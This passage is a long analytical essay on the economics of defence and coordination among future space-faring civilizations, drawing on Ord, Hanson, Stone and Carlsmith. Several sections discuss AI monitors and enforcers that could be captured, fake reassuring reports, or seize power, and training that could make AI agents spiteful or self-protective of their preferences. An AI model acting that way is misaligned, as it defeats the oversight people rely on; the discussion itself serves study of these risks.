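Cosmic expansion may eventually remove most possible attackers. Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours together in the Local Group, which has about 55 galaxies. The distances between such groups are growing, and will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that after about 150 billion years, nothing that leaves one group will ever reach another, even at the speed of light. He calls this period the era of isolation. A disaster in one group could then no longer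 spread to the others. Busha, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *Future Evolution of Cosmic Structure in an Accelerating Universe*, calculate that the Local Group will become isolated after 175 billion years.

Weapons launched before the cutoff could arrive long after it, but the expansion of the universe would weaken them by stretching light to lower energies and slowing projectiles relative to the galaxies they pass. A projectile launched at 90 percent of the speed of light would slow to about 6 percent after cosmic distances had doubled five times, and would have about 1/600 of its original kinetic energy.

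If guarding could stop after 150 billion years, a force using 10²⁸ watts would consume less than a billionth of the civilization's fuel. With 2.5 percent of the fuel, the civilization could run a force 66 million times larger for the same period, using about 1.6 percent as much power as the Milky Way's stars now emit. Defence against other groups therefore seems to require only a small share of a civilization's fuel, even if it intends to live for 10²⁰ years.

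Cosmic expansion gives no protection against rivals in the same group of galaxies, because it places no limit on contact within a group that gravity holds together (*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, 2022). Ord expects Andromeda, the attacker in Millidge's imagined war, to have merged with the Milky Way by the time isolation begins, and the remaining small galaxies to have joined them after about 450 billion years. After the merger, two civilizations that began 2.5 million light-years apart would live among the same stars, at distances where Millidge finds that defence has only a small advantage.

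A civilization could also gather more stars to guard. *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018) estimates that a civilization able to move stars at a tenth of the speed of light could increase the starlight available in the Local Group 30 billion years from now by a factor of several thousand. A guard force of fixed size would then use a much smaller share of the total. But the stars would be vulnerable in transit, and rivals within the Local Group would have several thousand times as much starlight to fight over.

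All these dates assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord notes that this is the standard model but is not settled. If dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, groups would never become isolated, and a civilization could keep meeting new neighbours for as long as it lasted.

If isolation comes and a single civilization controls its whole group, that civilization could recover much of the energy it had given up for safety. Fusion leaves 99.3 percent of the fuel's mass behind, mostly as helium. With no one left to attack fixed sites, the civilization could collect this leftover mass and feed it to black holes, so the 98 percent loss would have been mostly a delay. If the civilization still shared its group with a hostile rival, the loss could last as long as the rivalry.

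## Keeping agreements and order despite light delay

Rivals within one group of galaxies could avoid much of this loss if they could rely on an agreement not to attack each other, but distance makes such an agreement harder to enforce. If a settlement d light-years away breaks it, the other side cannot see the breach for d years, and its response cannot arrive until at least 2d years after the breach.

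If the violator's arms double every year, it will have 256 times as many when the fastest response arrives from 4 light-years away, eight years later. For a response from 10 light-years away, the factor is about a million. At 50 light-years, it would be 10³⁰, but the violator would run out of energy and matter long before then. A settlement that already spends 2.5 percent of its output on arms can increase that only 40-fold, which takes a little over five years of doubling. The settlement would reach that limit before a response could arrive from even the nearest star. An outside force therefore has to be able to defeat everything the violator could build, however little it had at the time of the breach.

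Only a beam could respond to a breach at the speed of light. In a 2022 post on alien war, which *Our Future* reprints, Hanson suggests that moving military resources faster than about 2 percent of the speed of light might be extremely expensive. At that speed, a fleet 4 light-years away would arrive 204 years after the breach, because news of the breach would take 4 years to reach it and the trip would take another 200.

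Defence dominance makes enforcement harder still, because it protects settlements that break the rules as well as peaceful ones. If attackers need 40 times the resources of defenders to take something, a star system that devotes everything to defence could hold out against 39 others of the same size.

Light delay does much less harm to self-defence, because an attack has to cross the same distance as the news of it. If a neighbour 4 light-years away starts arming in year 0 and fires its beams in year 8, the defender sees the arming begin in year 4 and the beams arrive in year 12, so both sides have eight years to prepare. The defender can stay lightly armed in peacetime if it would notice a build-up as soon as the light from it arrives and could build defences as fast as its neighbour builds weapons. If the neighbour can hide its preparations, or if defences take longer to build than weapons,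 the defender must always be ready for a fully armed neighbour.

Distance also gives an agent that cheats more time to enjoy what it has taken, such as an empty star it had promised to leave alone. In the repeated contest between two disarmed rivals, neither gains by cheating if each values the next period at least two-thirds as much as the present one. If a period lasts eight years, each must value next year at least 95 percent as much as this year. At 1,000 light-years, where a period lasts 2,000 years, the figure is 99.98 percent. Agents that care equally about all times would meet both conditions.

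### Inspectors who live with the other side

Each party could station inspectors in the other's territory. Inspectors who only send reports would help uncover hidden weapons, but their reports would still take d years to reach home. Inspectors who could act on the spot, for example by cutting the power to a forbidden shipyard, would avoid this delay.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes something similar for the colonies of a single civilization. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, called the nightwatchman, that would keep a decisive strategic advantage in the colony the probe founded. It might have to monitor industrial build-up and the creation of other superintelligent systems. The proposal might also mean delaying launches until people had thought carefully about the nightwatchman's rules, and perhaps until technology was nearly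 mature. A thousand-year delay would be a millionth of the lifetime of a civilization that lasted a billion years, but a rival that didn't wait could claim the best stars in the meantime.

Inspectors might need few resources. A delegation that used a billionth of the Sun's output would have about 20,000 times as much power as humanity uses today. Delegations of that size from a star system's ten nearest neighbours would together use a hundred-millionth of its output. But if each of 100 billion systems sent a delegation to every other, the delegations in each system would need a hundred times its output. Inspectors would therefore have to come from a few neighbours or from a body that everyone trusted. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups that disagree but are willing to compromise could create such a body by jointly designing AI systems that represent all their interests, and arming those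 systems to enforce the compromise.

Resident inspectors have to stay loyal while surrounded by their host's machines. The host might capture them, alter them, and keep sending reports to their home that all is well. Secret codes in the reports would prevent this only if the host could not extract the codes. The host is also at risk, because inspectors strong enough to stop a breach may be strong enough to seize power. Two rivals that exchanged such inspectors would each replace a threat several light-years away with one inside its own territory.

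### Settlers bound before departure

A civilization could instead build the agreement into its settlers' goals before they leave. Finnveden and colleagues argue that distance would not prevent this, because each expedition could keep the original values without ever communicating with the others again. If two branches later met and had come to pursue those values differently, they could settle their differences with a procedure that both had kept unchanged since departure. For example, both might carry the same stored AI judge and agree to start it afresh when they met.

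This would use very few resources once the civilization had designed and tested the settlers. But it assumes that the settlers' goals are right from the start and never drift, and that the rules cover situations nobody foresaw.

A central authority could rule on unforeseen cases, and Finnveden and colleagues favour having one interpret complex goals as far as light delay allows. If every outpost keeps its own interpretation, small differences might lead to conflict. But a settlement 1,000 light-years away would wait 2,000 years for an answer. A civilization that wanted only to survive the end of the Earth could avoid such long waits by occupying a few nearby systems, but it would leave almost all of the galaxy unused.

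Even very reliable settlers would sometimes break the agreement. If 100 billion expeditions each had a one in a billion chance of abandoning it, about a hundred would do so. Those hundred would be too weak to fight the rest unless they could spread into unclaimed space or had a weapon that one system could use against all the others.

A procedure for settling differences has a similar weakness. It works if both branches still want to follow it, and a branch that has grown much stronger may not. Also, if the procedure weighted each branch by population, both would have a reason to make as many copies of themselves as possible before they met.

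| Remedy | What it uses up | What it assumes about goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who report | A tiny share of output | Inspectors stay loyal and the host cannot alter them |
| Inspectors who can act | The same, plus enough force to stop a breach | The same, and inspectors never use that force to take over |
| Commitments built into settlers | Design and testing, and perhaps a delay before launch | Every settlement keeps its goals without outside correction |
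| A procedure for meeting again | Almost nothing | Both branches still accept the procedure, including the stronger one |

### Settlements that grow apart

Hanson expects settlements to diverge. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he predicts that central authorities will want to ban interstellar colonies or control them tightly, because independent colonies could let their populations explode, change their values, and compete with industries at home. But control looks very hard to maintain, since decisions cannot wait for approval from far away, and distant colonists cannot take part in government as equals without slowing it down. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back to the Solar System* argues that no government could rule colonies beyond the nearest few stars over the long term. A government could choose settlers with particular values, but this would give it only uncertain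 control, so it might prefer to send missions that bring resources home.

Torres argues in Nautilus that different planets and space habitats would cause their inhabitants to evolve into different species. AI agents that copy themselves exactly would not change in this way, but selection could still act on them. Hanson argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that because travel speed is limited, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. Settlements that send out more expeditions have more descendants, whatever their founders wanted. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson argues that the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

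A simple calculation shows why the early period matters. Suppose the number of settlements doubles each generation until they fill a galaxy of 100 billion systems. If one settlement abandons the agreement when there are a thousand, and its descendants triple each generation, they will hold about 92 percent of the galaxy when the empty stars run out 23 generations later. If the first settlement to abandon it does so when there are a million, its descendants will end up with less than 0.1 percent. Real settlements could not keep multiplying at these rates, because those in the interior would have no empty stars nearby. Still, checking the first few thousand expeditions carefully would be worth far more than checking the last few billion.

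Selection also requires a chain of settlements founding other settlements. It would have little effect in a civilization that launched probes from home to every star at once.

If settlements diverge, they may have to devote more resources to security as the number of rivals grows. Hanson points out that parts of a civilization that cooperate no better with each other than with strangers should be equally wary of all their neighbours, whatever their origin. If they cooperate better with each other, they might tax the interior heavily and send the resources to the border, long before they know anything about the civilization on the other side. When two such civilizations meet, most of those forces may turn out to be wasted. Hanson thinks this could use up much, or even the vast majority, of the available resources. It would require civilizations that plan very far ahead, governments strong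 enough to collect the taxes, military resources that are easy to move and hard to convert back, and only a small advantage for defence.

### Disasters that spread from one system

Divergence is more dangerous if a single settlement can destroy all the others, for example with vacuum decay or self-replicating killer probes. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* also lists strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Stone thinks the most likely cause of such destruction is a deliberate attempt to end enormous suffering, but an accident would do as much damage.

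Stone's point that small risks add up also applies to a fully settled galaxy. If each of 100 billion (10¹¹) independent systems has a one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) chance per millennium of starting such a disaster, the expected number of disasters per millennium is 10¹¹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.1. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 percent. Over a million years, the expected number is 100, and the chance of none is practically zero. To keep the total risk over a billion years to 1 percent, each system's chance would have to be no more than one in 10¹⁹ per millennium.

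In a comment on the essay, Ord notes that a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems goes through 100 billion centuries of this risk in every century. His simple model shows why some expansion still makes a civilization safer. Each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone, and survivors can resettle lost planets. The civilization's chance of extinction per century is 10 percent with one planet, falls to a minimum of about seven in a million with six, and rises to 63 percent with a million. The numbers are arbitrary, but the model shows that adding planets eventually adds more risk than it removes.

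Ord suspects that the risk depends on the number of independently governed systems, because a well-governed system need not be as dangerous as its least responsible inhabitant. Doubling the population of each system might then add little risk.

Another commenter, MichaelStJules, objected that Stone treats the chances as more independent than they are. If a disaster is physically impossible, no number of attempts will cause it, so the total risk cannot exceed the chance that it is possible. Stone replied that a civilization would still have to know whether it faced no risk or a very small one, and he was not sure how it could find out.

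For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 physicists about one of these possibilities, and 20 replied. On average, they gave a 45.6 percent chance that empty space could decay at all. If it could, the average chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay was 18.8 percent according to the paper, though the individual answers it describes would average at least 25.5 percent. Multiplying the chance of decay being possible by either figure gives roughly a one in ten chance that such technology could reliably trigger it.

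Of the 20 people whose answers made up that average, eleven said technology had no chance of triggering the decay, and five put the chance at 90 percent or more. Some of the first group argued that the hot early universe, or natural events since then, would already have triggered it. The second group argued that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden disputes this in his comments on Stone's essay. For example, the laws of physics describe how a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms would behave, but the observable universe contains far too little matter to make one.

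A civilization may be able to defend itself against other hazards, such as self-replicating machines. Finnveden expects AI monitors to travel with settlers and prevent them from causing disasters that no defence could stop. He thinks interstellar settlement is difficult enough that very capable AI will probably come first and have plenty of time to find solutions.

### How much policing would take

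Monitors would have to stop a disaster themselves, because help from the nearest star would take years to arrive and no warning can outrun vacuum decay. They would also have to be extremely reliable. A calculation like Stone's, using the figures above, gives an expected 100,000 disasters in a billion years for an unpoliced galaxy, if the first did not end everything. To reduce the total risk to 1 percent, monitors would have to stop all but one in ten million.

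This reliability need not take many resources. Three layers of monitors that each missed one attempt in a thousand would together miss one in a billion, if their failures were independent. If each layer used a millionth of a system's output, policing would take 0.0003 percent, far less than the share that humans spend on armed forces. But if a flaw common to all three layers let through one attempt in 100,000, the galaxy could still average one disaster every billion years.

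The share would depend mainly on how easily monitors could recognise dangerous activities. Physicists in the survey suggested that triggering vacuum decay might require a particle accelerator as large as the Sun, or artificial black holes. Monitors could look for such projects without watching everyone. Preventing a disaster that someone could start with a small, ordinary-looking machine would require much closer surveillance, which could occupy anything from a tiny fraction of a civilization's agents to half of them.

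In either case, policing would have to reach nearly every system and never stop. If 1 percent of systems had no monitors, those systems alone would create a 0.1 percent risk of disaster per millennium, or a thousand expected disasters over a billion years. Empty systems might need monitors too, because self-replicating machines are hardest to stop if they can multiply unseen. A machine that doubled its numbers every year would have about a million copies by the time a response arrived from 10 light-years away.

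### Limiting what settlements can do

Essays on this subject often describe the policing in absolute terms. Stone's first essay calls for a system of government that spreads at least as fast as settlement, cannot be overthrown or evaded, knows every way to cause a disaster, and can see and stop anyone attempting one. The government should also be able to deal with alien civilizations. Stone says several of these requirements basically describe God.

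Stone's follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, looks for less demanding arrangements. In it, he says physics probably favours defence in space, whereas in the first essay he expected attackers to have the advantage. He puts the probability that such disasters are real and could destroy a galactic civilization at between 20 and 70 percent, "depending on the day". He argues that the danger arises only if the agents are powerful, numerous and likely to diverge, so removing any one of these conditions would greatly reduce it.

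A civilization could limit power by capping what each owner controls below the amount needed to cause a disaster, and giving an enforcer more than the cap. Suppose the cap is one star, and an enforcer sits at the centre of every group of a thousand stars. If attack and defence take equal resources, the output of two stars, or 0.2 percent of the group's total, could be enough to subdue a violator. If attack takes 40 times as much as defence, the enforcer needs the output of more than 40 stars, or over 4 percent. In the Sun's neighbourhood, a thousand stars occupy a sphere about 45 light-years in radius, so news of a breach at the edge could take 45 years to reach the enforcer, and even a beam sent in response would take another 45 to reach the violator. Smaller groups would allow faster responses but would need more enforcers.

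Stone suggests that the enforcer could use its resources for agreed purposes when nobody was breaking the rules, so less would be wasted than in an ordinary army. But an enforcer might become corrupt, change its values or cause a disaster itself. Neighbours could enforce the cap together instead, though a few could ignore it and combine their resources. A cap would not prevent disasters that took little energy to start.

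A third arrangement would build a monitoring system into the infrastructure of every settlement. It would delete any information unrelated to a possible disaster and raise the alarm when it found something relevant. This would intrude less on the inhabitants, but someone nearby would still need the power to act on the alarm.

To prevent divergence, a civilization could put the same AI in charge everywhere. If all 100 billion systems made exactly the same decisions, they would amount to one chance of disaster instead of 100 billion, and the risk in the example would fall from 10 percent to one in a trillion per millennium. But a mistake in the shared design could affect every settlement. Stone also considers whether advanced civilizations might come to agree on moral questions without enforcement. It would be enough that none of them wanted to risk destroying the rest.

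Having fewer independent agents would also reduce the danger. Machines without goals of their own could harvest distant stars for a civilization that stayed at home, or people could live in virtual worlds that gave them no way to affect anything outside. Either approach would preserve most of the galaxy's resources if the machines were reliable. A civilization that never left the solar system would need no interstellar police, but it would give up all but one star in a galaxy of 100 billion. Stone rejects that option, and would also consider it a waste to spend 90 percent of every system's resources on protection.

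## Rivals that will not bargain

Agreements to limit arms or police a galaxy depend on most agents disliking waste. Two rivals that each spend half their output on weapons would both gain by stopping, so they have a reason to agree to stop. In a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes this waste from a harder kind, in which one side wants what the other regards as waste. That side already has what it wants, so nobody can offer it a better deal.

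The talk builds on the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which is roughly that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage when competing with other agents. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants happy lives can gather resources, arm and negotiate in the same way, and differ only in what they finally build. If one finds a better strategy, the other can copy it.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is the locust, an agent that values only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A locust that reached a new galaxy might burn all of it to travel 1 percent faster to the next. The paperclip maker would not do this, because it would have no galaxy left to turn into paperclips. Less exotic agents can have an advantage too. For example, an agent that does not care what its successors want saves the resources that others use to keep their copies loyal.

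### An arms race that one side enjoys

In the contest model, an ordinary rival ends up much poorer facing a locust than facing another ordinary rival. Suppose two rivals have 100 units each, all of them exposed, and m is 1. If both are ordinary and fail to agree, each spends 50 on arms and ends up with 50. If one is a locust, it puts all 100 of its units into weapons because it likes having them. The ordinary rival then does best by spending 41 units on arms. It produces 59 with the rest, loses most of that to the locust, and ends up with 17.

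A civilization spends less on arms against a locust than it would against an ordinary rival, because the locust produces nothing worth taking, but the civilization ends up with only a third as much. If just 5 percent of its output is exposed, its best reply is to have no arms and let the locust take that 5 percent. A low defence share can therefore mean that resistance is not worthwhile.

An owner only has to make an attack unprofitable to deter ordinary attackers, but to keep everything from a locust it has to be able to stop whatever the locust sends. Making an attack unprofitable may also deter a locust that cares about long-term growth, since a losing attack would shrink it, but not one that enjoys the fighting and burning. If attack takes 40 times as many resources as defence, the owner needs 2.5 percent of its resources to hold off a locust as rich as itself, 25 percent if the locust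 is ten times as rich, and everything it has if the locust is 40 times as rich.

Threats can also fail against rivals that will not bargain. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, assumes that nobody would invade settled territory, because an owner able to turn matter into energy could burn its own resources and leave the invader with a loss. He makes an exception for invaders that want something other than resources.

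It is unclear how often such agents would arise. Carlsmith admits that the locust is an edge case, picked from all possible goals because it defeats coordination. Carlsmith takes some hope from this, since the process that produces real competitors may never produce a locust. A locust would also have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, at least if it had capable rivals. But Carlsmith also expects a gradual pull toward locust-like goals. Agents usually want weapons and growth as a means to something else, and those that come to want them for their own sake may do slightly better than the rest.

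### Spite and unforgivingness

Other preferences, such as spite, can make agreement difficult without making an agent better at competing. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines spite as wanting to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. A spiteful agent may target everyone, a particular group, or anyone who seems to have wronged it.

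Spite makes war more attractive, because a spiteful state counts damage to the other side as a benefit. In Fearon's example of two states dividing $100, an ordinary state accepts any share above the $30 it could expect from a war. The table shows how this changes when one state is spiteful.

| How the spiteful state values $1 lost by its rival | Smallest share it accepts | Range of deals left |
|---|---|---|
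| $0 (no spite) | $30 | $40 |
| $0.50 | $43 | $27 |
| $1 | $50 | $20 |
| It cares about nothing else | $70 | None |

Mild spite still allows a deal, but smaller mistakes can prevent one. If the ordinary state overestimates its chance of winning by 25 percentage points, it demands at least $55. It can still reach a deal with a rival that accepts $43, but not with one that insists on $50.

Clifton describes a second extreme, unforgivingness, in which an agent would rather punish its counterpart forever than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. Two unforgiving agents that prefer different settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. Clifton considers the extremes quite unlikely and is more concerned about milder versions, called *conflict-prone preferences*. These include a taste for risk, which makes an agent more willing to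 gamble on war.

Training could produce such preferences by accident. Macé and colleagues suggest four ways this could happen, based mainly on theory and human behaviour rather than experiments with AI systems.

The most direct way to produce agents that will not bargain is to select them by rank. Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one gives up 1 point to make the other lose 3. It now leads 9 to 7, so a developer who keeps the higher scorer selects the agent that made both worse off.

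Spite can also work as a commitment. Others may give in to an agent known to accept heavy losses in order to hurt them, so training against opponents that give in can reward spite even if the agent rarely has to act on it.

An AI that learns from people may copy those who retaliate when it does them no good.

Finally, a policy of punishing cheaters severely may be sensible in training but generalise badly. If the threat makes every agent cooperate, no agent ever carries out the punishment, so training never corrects it for being too harsh.

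Developers could score agents on their own results instead of their rank, leave out zero-sum games that teach nothing else useful, and filter vengeful behaviour out of human data. This is difficult because agents sometimes have to punish cheats, and testers have to tell useful deterrence from spite. An agent known to be mild might also get worse offers, though Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since rivals may not know how spiteful it is. They consider the work worthwhile because agents tend to protect whatever preferences they have, so the effects of a small change in training could last a very long time. But they are not confident that it would succeed in AI systems whose developers had otherwise failed to instil the intended goals.

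### The race for empty stars

Rivals can also waste resources without attacking each other, by racing to claim stars that nobody owns. Fuel burned only to arrive before someone else counts as overhead, even though it would not appear in a military budget. In Hanson's 1998 model of colonization, such a race could consume nearly everything that colonists can use quickly.

The model assumes that colonies differ in their values or can change them, that each decides for itself, and that an empty star belongs to whoever arrives first. It leaves out differences in the resources needed to defend a star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches probes, most of which are lost on the way.

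Suppose the typical colony at the frontier builds 1,000 probes, of which 1 percent survive, so it founds ten new colonies. Another colony launches its probes earlier, when it has built only 200. It founds two colonies, but its descendants move outward faster and still grow in number. After enough generations, they make up the whole frontier. A third colony can then overtake them by launching even fewer probes, even earlier. This stops only when each colony founds one new colony on average, because any lineage that launched even fewer would die out.

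Hanson writes the number of new colonies that each colony founds, before counting stars that others have already taken, as

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources the colony has when it launches, C is the cost of a probe, and A is the number of probes it must launch for one to survive. Selection favours the highest average speed for which G is at least 1, and at that speed G is exactly 1. All the growth at one star then goes into replacing the probes lost on the way to the next.

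The price colonists would pay for sturdier probes gives an idea of the waste. If the risk of loss is the same in every light-year and only one probe in a trillion survives the trip, halving the risk per light-year raises the survival rate to one in a million. A colony at the frontier would therefore pay up to a million times as much for each sturdier probe.

Colonists who fall behind inherit the same preferences and hurry after the frontier instead of building anything lasting. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. The colonists may leave a star intact, for example, because dismantling it would take too long to help in the race. A slower wave of colonists with other preferences could later use what the first one left. Hanson presents his assumptions as reasonable but not the only reasonable ones, and leaves to later work whether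 colonies could coordinate, through property rights or otherwise.

### What a patient racer gives up

An agent with other goals can enter the same race and hardly fall behind. A probe already has to carry star maps, designs for factories and an AI to run them, so instructions for what to do after the race add almost nothing to its weight. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. Cosmic expansion limits how far any probe can go, which keeps the gap from growing until it matters, as it eventually would in an endless universe. Error correction can keep the instructions intact on the way.

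The patient agent would have to burn resources as fast as the locusts do while stars remained ahead, but it would have no reason to burn the last stars it reached. How much it could save depends on the number of jumps. The table assumes that stars are spread evenly through a sphere, that colonists cross it in jumps of equal length, and that they use up every star except those reached on the last jump.

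| Jumps from the centre to the edge | Share of stars reached on the last jump |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 100 | 3% |

The patient agent keeps most of the value in the territory it wins if it expands in a few long jumps, but little of it if it makes a hundred jumps. Sandberg similarly argues that selection has much less influence when probes fly directly to distant galaxies, because there are few generations. Hanson's conclusion is therefore much stronger for colonists who hop from star to star than for a civilization that launches everything from home.

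Physics may also limit how much energy racers can usefully put into speed. In Sandberg's model, a civilization turns part of its matter into probes and the rest into energy to launch them. If a tenth becomes probes, they travel at 99.5 percent of the speed of light. If only a hundredth does, they travel at 99.995 percent and arrive about 5 million years earlier over a billion light-years. The group with more resources can always launch faster probes than its rival, if each can see what the other is doing. But thin gas between the stars heats a fast probe, and once everyone has reached the speed limit this sets, burning more fuel gains nothing. Sandberg estimates that a cube one metre across reaches the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor (γ) of about 12, and a metre-long needle at about 96. The second fleet would have a γ of 100, which is too fast for either shape.

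Launching early can even be a mistake. Over a billion light-years, a probe launched a year later arrives first if the delay makes it faster by slightly more than a billionth of the speed of light. Racers whose technology is still improving may therefore do better to wait, unless they expect a richer rival to beat them once both are ready.

If a patient civilization started at the same time as the locusts and expanded just as fast, each would end up with about half the stars, and the patient civilization would then have to guard its half against the locusts.

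### Limiting the competition

Locusts will not bargain, so Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require preventing them from arising or becoming powerful. A civilization could forbid creating them. It could also limit settlement, reproduction or arms build-up, which would slow locusts even if nobody had identified them.

These limits create dangers too, because enforcers strong enough to suppress every dangerous competitor could become tyrants or stop beneficial growth and experimentation. Carlsmith compares them to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. Preventing drift towards locust-like goals would also take foresight, because each step might look harmless.

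Carlsmith says that if only a small range of goals gives an unfair advantage, it helps to keep only agents with those goals from gaining power. Such a ban would do less damage than a general limit on growth, but it is harder to apply because enforcers have to recognise agents' goals as well as count their ships. An agent that wants to expand forever would look the same for millions of years as one that wants to expand first and build gardens later. Enforcers might have to inspect both agents' code or restrict both.

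### Neighbours nobody has met

Unknown aliens might be willing to sign a treaty, but a civilization cannot negotiate with aliens it has not met, so it has to choose its defences first. Two peaceful civilizations could therefore each arm for a very long time before discovering that neither had needed to.

The choice depends on the chance of meeting an attacker. If that chance is 5 percent and an undefended civilization would lose everything, a defence that always worked would be worth up to 5 percent of the civilization's resources, and one that worked half the time would be worth up to 2.5 percent.

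The spending could probably wait. *AGI and Lock-in* cites modelling in which humanity's descendants would first see another civilization billions of years from now, even on assumptions favourable to aliens. Carlsmith suspects life is so rare that there may be nobody within reach. If aliens a billion light-years away began expanding towards us at 99 percent of the speed of light, their light would arrive about 10 million years before they did, ignoring cosmic expansion. At 99.99 percent, the warning would shrink to 100,000 years. Either period might be long enough to build defences against settlers or projectiles, but not against beams, which give no warning.

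A civilization could therefore save its resources until it saw someone coming, which favours agents that save their fuel over those that use it at once. Its factories would still need to be able to make weapons after a billion years of peace.

Limits on competition at home could weaken this defence. A questioner at the talk worried that a civilization with such limits would lose to aliens without them, and Carlsmith agreed that it would lose or get caught in an arms race if it met fully grown power maximisers. The danger depends on which limits the civilization chose. A ban on creating locusts would leave its fleets and factories intact, but a ban on settling other stars could leave it with one star against a rival that owned whole galaxies.

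According to *AGI and Lock-in*, civilizations that encounter each other can each keep what they have if nobody can threaten occupied territory, but the outcome is hard to predict if invasion or destruction is feasible.

### What an 80 percent chance of strong defence is worth

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it overstated the danger of locusts. The commenter put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 percent, and concluded that leaving locusts unchecked would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value on average. The 80 percent is a personal judgement based on how far apart things are in space and how hard they are to reach.

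The step from 80 to 20 assumes that locusts destroy nothing if defence is strong and everything if it is weak. It also leaves out what others spend on defence. The table keeps the 80 percent and changes the other assumptions.

| If defence is strong | If defence is weak | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing lost | Everything lost | 20% |
| Nothing lost | Half lost | 10% |
| Others spend 2.5% on defence | Everything lost | 22% |
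| Locusts settle a quarter of the stars first, and others spend 2.5% of the rest | Everything lost | 41.5% |

The last row matters most, because a strong defence would also protect any stars that locusts reached first.

The share needed for a strong defence could also be much higher than 2.5 percent. The commenter mentioned that the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets because they cannot dodge. If owners had to give up such structures to be safe, the lost output would count against the 80 percent of cases in which defence wins. The commenter also set aside vacuum decay, but put the chance that some agents could trigger it at around 40 percent.

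The commenter agreed that serious precautions against locusts would be necessary if defence was weak, or while its strength was unknown. A civilization might have to decide whether to permit locusts before it had fought any war in space. If defence then proved strong, the civilization could not remove the locusts it had allowed to settle.
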